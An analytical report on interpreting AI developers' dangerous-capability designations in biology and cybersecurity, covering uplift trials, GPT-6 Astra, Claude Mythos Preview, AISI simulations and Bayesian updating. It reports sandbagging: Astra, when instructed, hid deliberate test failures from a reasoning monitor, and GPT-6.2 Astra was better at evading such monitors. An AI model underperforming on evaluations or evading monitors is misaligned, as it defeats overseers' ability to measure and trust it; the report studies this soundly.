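One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a task and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If the main obstacle is this kind of skill, novices' results will improve only slowly as models get better.

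The other explanation is that the models of 2025 gave poor advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a reanalysis, by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, of the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis concentrated on the DNA task, the only one in which the AI group had done worse. The task begins with choices that a person can make at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far, the original paper had recorded 56 as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the hands-on lab work.

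The notebooks were evidence against that. Many participants had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the rate under the original count.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group against 18% of the internet group. That estimate is generous, because the people who chose badly may also have been less skilled at lab work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models don't, and that the older models handled badly worded questions less well. Part of the barrier that the trial measured therefore came from a weakness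 in the models that developers have since reduced.

### Does the trial refute the designation?

A critic of Anthropic could argue that the trial included Opus 4 and found no effect, so Opus 4 lacked the dangerous ability and the designation was wrong.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that AI had "no effect", but much better evidence against a large effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. At the planned rate, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. So few people finished in either group that two more completions among the AI users would have put them ahead. The team calculated afterward that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. Doubling the odds means raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which would matter a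 great deal to anybody worried about weapons.

The participants also do not represent everyone who might misuse a model. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. For instance, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of failing experiments. A determined person might learn to use the tools better and would have more than eight weeks. But the participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones. The trial could therefore have underestimated or overestimated the risk.

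People with training may also gain more than novices, since they know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer. The evidence is suggestive but thin. In an early OpenAI trial with GPT-4, biologists with doctorates improved the accuracy of their written answers by 0.88 points out of 10, and students by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Reports of actual use also involve trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described five cases of scientists using Claude for biology research that raised concerns about weapons. Anthropic disclosed these cases in September 2026. They show that trained people ask for this kind of help, but not how much difference the help made.

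Novices are still worth studying. They vastly outnumber trained virologists, so a small gain for each novice might add more to the total risk than a larger gain for each virologist. Anthropic's threshold for Opus 4 was also specifically about people with basic technical backgrounds, so the Active Site participants are close to the right group for judging that designation. Expert uplift is a reason to worry about the models in general, but it only weakly supports what Anthropic announced in May 2025.

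The last step fails because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule the ability out, and a trial that leaves room for a doubling of the odds does not rule it out either. The trial is good evidence against the claim that Opus 4 could take a novice most of the way to a weapon, so anyone who read the announcement as a finding to that effect was probably wrong. But the announcement did mean that the available tests could no longer clear the best models, and that is still true.

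Whether the designation was an early warning depends on the models that followed, and the evidence about them is fairly weak. METR notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. In September 2026, a little over 15 months after the Opus 4 announcement, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached its threshold for known weapons. If that judgment is correct, the 2025 designation gave outsiders more than a year's notice. But Anthropic made both judgments and used a reworded threshold for the second, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

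A more recent trial with novices does little to settle the matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese one. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but acknowledged the small sample and one extreme result. Comparing the two models shows little about how much either adds to what novices can find on the internet, and the sample was too small to distinguish between the models or to establish that neither helps. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

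### The zone of ambiguity

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which placed biological risk in a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence. It described the results as ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. It did not name the trial, but its staff had helped with Active Site's trial, whose results had come out six days earlier.

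Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence from its tests to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it wrote that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. The designation was enough to justify safeguards on Anthropic's own products, at a cost the company called reasonable, but it gave competitors and legislatures much less reason to act.

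Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, wrote more bluntly in his personal account that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after turning on the protections, despite extensive work that included a well-funded randomized trial. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk and late enough to persuade the rest of the world.

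He said the gap between being unable to show that risk is low and being able to show that it is high could be vast, and he expected Anthropic to spend a long time in it. To show high risk, a developer needs something like the Active Site trial with a clear positive result. According to METR, that trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A biosecurity funder who waits for a developer to prove that the risk is high may therefore wait through several generations of models, while one who acts at the first precautionary designation will have very little evidence to act on.

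Righetti still thinks developers should have safeguards working before any trial shows they are needed. To gather evidence, he proposes running randomized trials about every six months, each with several models, alongside the quick tests. He sees the shortage of people who can run such trials as a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests that AI companies could pool the funding or that government institutes could run them.

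A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would now have a known baseline, but it would settle the question only if the effect were large. With about 76 people in each group, a rise of 15 percentage points would probably show up. By the standard formula, detecting a doubling of the odds nine times in ten would take more than 400 people per group. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, another trial of the same size will probably be inconclusive too. The forecasters also said that if a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

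## Demonstrated capability: the cybersecurity designations of 2026

Active Site's laboratory trial lasted eight weeks and ended with nine people completing the core tasks. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a developer can often learn within a day or two whether a model can carry out a dangerous task itself. Developers can therefore base a designation on what a model has demonstrated in tests.

In cybersecurity, the dangerous thing is usually an exploit, which uses a flaw in software to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. An evaluator can test a model by putting a copy of the software on an isolated machine and hiding a secret string there that only a successful intruder could read. If the model returns the string, the exploit worked. The test harms nobody and the evaluator can repeat it hundreds of times, whereas an equally direct test in biology would require making a weapon.

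OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns what novices can do with a model's help, so testing it directly requires novices, whereas its Critical threshold in cybersecurity concerns what the model can do without human help.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies both kinds of designation to one model. In biology, OpenAI treats Astra as High only as a precaution. Astra scored above the line OpenAI set on three of four question sets about laboratory work, but OpenAI may retire two of those three because models now do so well on them. OpenAI also notes that laboratory trials might change the conclusion. In cybersecurity, OpenAI states that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

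A positive result is also harder for a model to distort, because an exploit that runs shows that the model can write one. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it has ever hidden an ability on its own initiative, but it does weaken any conclusion that depends on a model failing a test.

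### Two statements about Astra

OpenAI based its August 7 statement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It had decided the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI gave no scores and described the evaluations as preliminary. An outsider could learn from the statement that Astra was probably better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, but not by how much.

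Twenty-five days later, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold, whereas Anthropic never settled the status of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI could answer quickly because its most informative tests took hours or days.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
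- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system has extra layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs more than one flaw to take it over.

OpenAI's plain-language version of the finding is a looser statement of the first condition. It describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". It omits severity levels, and "well-protected" may be a lower standard than "hardened". OpenAI does not state separately whether Astra meets the second condition.

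### The test results

The easiest result to quote is Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the maintainers' fix, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. It gets full credit if it manages to run code of its choice in any of five attempts, and partial credit for intermediate steps.

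OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra could have read about these flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. Recalling published flaws is useful to an attacker, but the task was meant to measure a different skill.

OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on this set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI allowed it longer attempts. While working on these tasks, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

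The fall from 100% to 39% does not show how much the leak had helped, because the new test is also harder. It measures whether the model ends up running its own code, which some of the 20 flaws may not allow. Astra's 39% is better evidence of a large improvement than its perfect score, because it was 3.4 times Sol's score on the new test, even with the relaxed limit, while the perfect score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old one.

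In the expert assessments, OpenAI's own security specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. Astra could also use the web and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of itself that work on parts of a problem. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The specialists then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI has withheld the products' names because some systems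 may still be unpatched.

Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. The main test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The table shows its results alongside those from OpenAI's tests.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | 78.5% |
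| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 recent flaws in V8 | 39.0% | 5.5% (11.5% with a relaxed limit) |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws in various software into working exploits | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 components like those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Reach a set goal on real products | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out multi-stage attacks | 59% on average | 27% on average |

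Astra beat Sol on every test in the table. But Irregular also ran a set of smaller tasks, and the two models scored almost the same on those that involved evading detection, at 52% and 51%. An attacker who can break in but gets noticed half the time is less of a threat to an organization with a good monitoring team than to one without.

### How well the evidence fits the definition

The evidence that Astra can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them is strong. OpenAI and Irregular both saw it do this on several kinds of software. The claim that it did so "without human intervention" is nearly as well supported. The specialists told Astra that its first browser target was the wrong version, but not how to attack the right one.

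The term "hardened" is harder to assess, because OpenAI reports success against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, whereas Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's top category, Elite. It did succeed against a browser engine, but with the browser's content sandbox switched off, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the computer.

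These findings don't necessarily conflict. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, while OpenAI let Astra search the web and spend 41 hours on one browser. The two organizations may also mean different things by "hardened", which neither account defines. Still, the evidence that Astra can defeat hardened systems comes from OpenAI's staff, and Irregular did not reproduce it.

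Whether Astra can do this in "many" hardened systems depends on whether OpenAI is counting products or machines. OpenAI describes two hardened products in detail, which is not many, but a popular browser runs on an enormous number of computers, so the condition is much easier to meet if it counts machines. Sandbox Bench adds ten more targets, nearly all with previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI notes that it doesn't rely on those components for its security because further layers surround them. Irregular's 86 solved challenges broaden the evidence, but their targets were not fully hardened.

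Neither company breaks down Astra's successes by severity, but the new ExploitBench set contains only high-severity flaws. Irregular's examples range from altering text messages on a phone without permission to running commands on a database server. A model that can exploit severe flaws can probably exploit mild ones too, so the missing breakdown matters less than the small number of hardened targets.

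The evidence also only partly covers the word "critical" in the definition. OpenAI's scenarios for catastrophic harm include disruption of industrial control systems and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance. OpenAI and Irregular describe successes against browsers, operating systems, phones, databases and similar software. Banks and power companies use all of these, but breaking into one of them is only a step toward either scenario.

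On a strict reading, the published evidence does not quite establish every part of the definition. OpenAI wrote "we now believe", and it still had to judge how many systems were enough to meet it. Testers have watched Astra find and exploit unknown flaws, so that judgment was about how widely it can do so. For Opus 4 in biology, by contrast, Anthropic could not say whether the model had the ability at all. A hospital's security team could reasonably accept that Astra can do this in widely used software but remain unsure how often it would succeed against a well-defended network.

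All of this applies to the model without its production safeguards. The version OpenAI released on September 3 will review code and help fix flaws, but it refuses to write even an exploit that would prove a flaw is real.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Five months before OpenAI's finding, Anthropic had a model with similar abilities but made no cybersecurity designation. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It instead gave access, through its Project Glasswing initiative, to organizations that maintain important software so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the initiative's first members.

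Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it had found that the model could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It reported the cybersecurity results in a separate chapter, which contains no threshold.

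The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its earlier risk assessment. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline, but that dispute does not concern whether Anthropic could release the model. U.S. law did not bar release either. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that California's transparency act does not explicitly prohibit the release of models that carry catastrophic risks.

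OpenAI acted differently in this respect in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical, first to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow over the coming days. It restricted only the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

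A restricted release and a crossed threshold are different events. Anthropic withheld a model that had crossed no cybersecurity threshold, and OpenAI released one that had crossed its highest cybersecurity threshold. A government that tracked only designations would have missed Mythos Preview in April. Taking the restricted release as proof of a crossed threshold would also have been a mistake, because it would have misread Anthropic's policy.

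It isn't clear whether Mythos Preview would have met OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic's description of the model is close to the threshold's first condition. But an outside tester whose results appear in the system card reported that the model could not find any novel way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

In its own browser test, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes in an older version of Firefox and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, without the browser's sandbox in place. Mythos Preview succeeded far more reliably than earlier Claude models, but almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so the high success rate shows reliability more than breadth. Across this test and a repeat without those two flaws, Mythos Preview exploited four flaws and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited one.

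### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview. It first gave the model "capture the flag" tasks, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

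Such tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines many. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute stopped each attempt at a fixed amount of computation and expected that more would have raised the scores.

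Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

The simulated networks had no defenders watching them and lacked some common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this was like a forward scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The comparison is a little harsh, since many real organizations have weak defenses, but it is a fair warning about how to interpret the 3 in 10 figure.

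The institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month later. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts at each, the difference could easily be due to chance. The Cooling Tower result is more interesting because no model had finished it before. The institute has begun building simulations with active defenses, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

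OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before Astra, OpenAI had rated no model above High in cybersecurity. A security team that relied on labels and release decisions would have seen one withheld model and one rated no higher than High, although both could take over the same simulated network.

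### The missing false-positive rate

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, had a more basic objection to Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview: Anthropic had not given false-positive rates, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, recommended Khlaaf's analysis and guessed that the model was probably not as bad as people said.

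A count of flaws means little without the false-positive rate. If a model reports 1,000 flaws and 900 are mistakes, the count is ten times too high, and the maintainers have to do most of the work of finding the 100 real ones. This objection applies to Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but not to the exploits that Anthropic and the institute saw working, because a flaw that doesn't exist can't be used to retrieve a hidden string.

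Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, reported that the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 90.6% of those they checked to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

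That is a respectable rate for a tool that works largely by itself, but Anthropic did not explain how it chose the 1,752. If it sent reviewers the most convincing reports first, the rate for the rest will be lower. Software companies that used the model on their own code also gave favorable accounts. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'.

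About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave a less flattering account, based on Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed flaws. The project had 26,153 findings by then, and 2,736 of them had reached the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of these, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Because withdrawals outnumbered fixes, Garrity questioned Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that are real, which was then 91.4%.

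The ledger doesn't settle that question. The 245 withdrawn findings are about 9% of all entries, close to the error rate that Anthropic's own figure implies. But 2,096 entries were still waiting for a confirmed fix, and the share could rise if some of those also turn out to be wrong. The comparison is also rough because Anthropic had sent some findings to maintainers without review, at the maintainers' request.

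Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that. The reviewers' figure of 62.4% in May had already suggested that Claude rates flaws as more severe than others do. Outsiders should discount Anthropic's counts of serious flaws considerably unless somebody other than the model has rated them.

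Results also vary greatly between projects. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos. Three were false, one described an ordinary bug, and one described a real vulnerability. Mozilla got much better results, perhaps partly because its own staff were working with the model.

The small number of fixes is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. In May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported, but many were still within the 90 days usually allowed for fixing a flaw before it is published. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Garrity accepts that AI tools are very useful for finding flaws and mainly objects that Anthropic's published figures are inconsistent. Its dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws when the ledger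 showed 202.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security researcher Bruce Schneier rejected the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. Mozilla's figures are some evidence against him, although they compare Mythos only with an older Claude model, and Anthropic itself acknowledges that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws. Mythos's advantage is clearer in exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox crashes that Anthropic used in its browser test, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

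Astra has less of a public record. OpenAI and Irregular have reported the flaws it found to the maintainers and are keeping the details private so that attackers can't use them. Outsiders will be able to check such claims as fixes appear, which is an advantage over claims about biology, but only months after the announcement.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working without OpenAI's production safeguards, and OpenAI said that Astra was not involved. At least one other system could therefore break into a real company's network before OpenAI had called any model "Critical".

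## How far an announcement, a denial or a silence should move an outsider's estimate

A security team that read OpenAI's August statement about Astra already had some opinion of what AI models could do to its software, and needed to know how far to change that opinion. A funder faces the same question on hearing that a model is below a threshold, or on hearing nothing. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer. The outsider starts with an estimate, called the prior, and needs two more figures: how probable the developer's statement or silence would be if the model had the ability, and how probable it would be if the model lacked it. The first of these two divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

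The likelihood ratio is the probability that the developer would make the statement if the model had reached the higher tier, divided by the probability that it would make the same statement if the model had not. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate that the model has reached the tier, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is 1, the estimate should not change, however alarming the statement sounds. The calculation is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% is 1 to 9. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

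### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models have a particular dangerous ability, so an outsider who knows nothing else about a model estimates a 10% chance that it has the ability. Three imaginary developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, handle such models differently.

Ash tests carefully and designates every model it cannot clear. It designates 95 of the 100 models that have the ability. Its tests are too crude to clear half of the 900 models that lack it, so it designates those 450 too. Of its 545 precautionary designations, 95 (17%) are of models with the ability. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.50, or 1.9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1.9 to 9, again 17%.

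Birch places a model in the higher risk tier only after its tests show the model doing the dangerous thing. Of the 100 models that have the ability, it designates 60, and its tests miss the other 40. It also mistakenly designates 27 of the 900 models that lack the ability. So 60 of Birch's 87 designations, or 69%, are right.

Cedar seldom tests anything. It stays silent about 90 of the 100 models that have the ability and 882 of the 900 that lack it. Of those 972 models, 9% have the ability, so Cedar's silence barely changes the outsider's initial estimate of 10%. By contrast, of the 455 models for which Ash makes no designation, only 5, or 1%, have the ability.

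| What the outsider observes | Probability if the ability is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash makes a precautionary designation | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 17% |
| Birch makes a demonstrated designation | 0.60 | 0.03 | 20 | 69% |
| Ash makes no designation | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Birch makes no designation | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 4% |
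| Cedar says nothing | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 9% |

Ash's announcement nearly doubles the odds, while its decision not to announce divides them by ten. When a developer readily places models in the higher tier, outsiders learn more from its decision to clear a model than from an announcement, even though newspapers report the announcements.

The 69% estimate depends heavily on how often Birch designates models that lack the ability. If it did so for 10% of them instead of 3%, it would make 90 mistaken designations alongside its 60 correct ones, and the estimate would fall to 40%. Even 3% may be too high for cybersecurity, since a working exploit is hard to produce by accident, while 10% could be too low for biology, where testers rely on written plans and question sets.

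Nobody can look up the real rates, because developers seldom go back and determine whether a model they designated as a precaution has the ability in question. OpenAI later confirmed the ability in Astra and Google cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but two cases are far too few to estimate Ash's 50%.

Astra is also an example of how to handle two statements about one model. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and in September that Astra met it. Multiplying the two illustrative ratios, 1.9 and 20, would give an estimate of 81%, which is too high. A developer whose tests demonstrate an ability could hardly have ruled it out a few weeks earlier, so the August statement adds no evidence to the September one. The outsider should replace the 17% estimate with 69%.

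### Expected announcements, shared tests and published scores

An announcement should move an outsider's estimate little if he or she expected it because he or she already believed the model had the ability. In November OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as its most capable released models for cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, commented, "To be expected" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). After GPT-6 Astra, few readers can have doubted that its successors would reach Critical. At Birch's ratio of 20, a demonstrated designation would move someone who was already 95% sure only to 99.7%.

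The developer might also have made the announcement whatever its tests found. Anthropic had decided in advance to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, so their activation for Opus 4 had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Outsiders can make a related mistake with forecasts by counting the same evidence twice. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and it made its first such designation in July. A funder who believed the forecast should have done most of the updating in June and only the remainder in July.

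Double counting is harder to notice when several companies make similar announcements. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether the best current models, taken together, have some ability, and three developers each make a precautionary designation. If their evidence were independent, the outsider could multiply the odds by 1.9 for each announcement, which would raise the estimate from 10% to 43%. If a single test decided all three designations, the first announcement would raise the estimate to 17% and the other two would add nothing.

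Real developers are somewhere in between, and much of their testing overlaps. OpenAI tests its models on SecureBio's virology questions, and Anthropic judged Opus 4 against the expert average on the same questions. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists ExploitBench, which OpenAI used for Astra. It also lists a test of predicting which altered virus shells will package correctly, a skill OpenAI tests too.

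A flaw in a shared test can mislead every company that uses it. If Astra's training data included pages about the ExploitBench flaws, other developers' training data may well have included them too. OpenAI also found a leak in one of its own biology tests. Each problem had exactly one right answer, which was meant to be hidden from the models, but some interim versions inferred it from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test. If three companies had been using it, all three could have reported progress in biology that was partly due to the leak.

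Companies define their risk tiers differently, which makes the tiers hard to compare. Outsiders can more easily compare scores on a shared test, provided the version is the same, but it is a mistake to treat those scores as separate confirmations.

If a developer chose a tier by applying a published rule to published scores, an outsider who had studied the scores could have worked out the tier before the announcement. The announcement adds information only to the extent that it reflects something unpublished, such as withheld results or what staff noticed while using the model.

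The scores can also show how much of a label comes from the developer's method. GPT-6 Astra passed one laboratory test, a set of 60 questions about practical know-how, only because OpenAI counted every refusal to answer as a correct answer. This raised its score from 63% to 90%, above the pass mark of 80%. The precaution is sensible, since a model that refuses may well know the answer, but an outsider who saw only that Astra had passed would overestimate what it had demonstrated. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training that made Astra refuse more often.

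### Denials backed by tests

When a developer reports that a model is below a threshold, the outsider needs to know how likely a capable model would have been to get the same report. A denial is strong evidence if the model failed by a wide margin on tests that any capable model should pass.

OpenAI's September finding that GPT-6 Astra was below Critical in biology comes fairly close to this. The Critical level concerns helping experts with novel threats, and OpenAI reasons that a model would need to be good at biological design to do that. It tested Astra on four tasks that involved predicting how proteins and viruses behave, three of them new and based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. It scored 0.40 on one test, where the threshold was 0.60, and 0.45 on another, where it was 0.75. It came closer on the virus-shell test, scoring 0.528 against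 a threshold of 0.600, but did no better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It based those for the three new tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are deliberately harmless substitutes for the abilities that worry OpenAI, and a model could in principle do badly on them and still be dangerous in some other way.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a more basic problem for denials, because a denial depends on the model having tried to do well on the tests. OpenAI has shown that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag undetected when told to. It later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored slightly lower on the tests for the High risk tier in biology. Mowshowitz doubted that either GPT-6.2 model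 deserved a Critical rating in biology, but he was not confident, and he gave possible sandbagging as a reason for concern.

In the worked example, if a capable model had a 20% chance of going undetected by Ash's tests instead of 5%, a clearance from Ash would leave the outsider's estimate at 4% rather than 1%, still well below the prior. Doubts about sandbagging therefore weaken a denial but don't make it worthless, unless the outsider thinks that capable models usually hide what they can do.

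### Anthropic's denials on AI research

Denials matter most when they concern the automation of AI research, because forecasts of when AI will reach a given level depend heavily on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, so outsiders have little to check the developers' statements against.

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, none of the 16 people surveyed thought that three months of improvements to the surrounding tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

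A survey like this has an advantage over a test because the respondents use the model for the work that the threshold describes, and they notice failures that a short task would not reveal. But 16 respondents is a small sample. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model was good enough, a random sample of 16 would have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them.

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had cut their task time by about 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%. Those tools were much weaker than today's, and the programmers overestimated AI's help rather than underestimating it, but the trial is still a reason not to treat staff impressions as measurements. Anthropic conceded that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

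Anthropic also acted as though its denial might be wrong. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to describe the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway. It had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that safety would not depend on the subjective judgment alone. An outsider should therefore read the February statement as "probably not", which is closer to Birch's missing designation than to a clearance from Ash.

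Two weeks later Anthropic replaced its policy. The new threshold was AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall pace of AI progress. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall pace, which is considerably harder to double.

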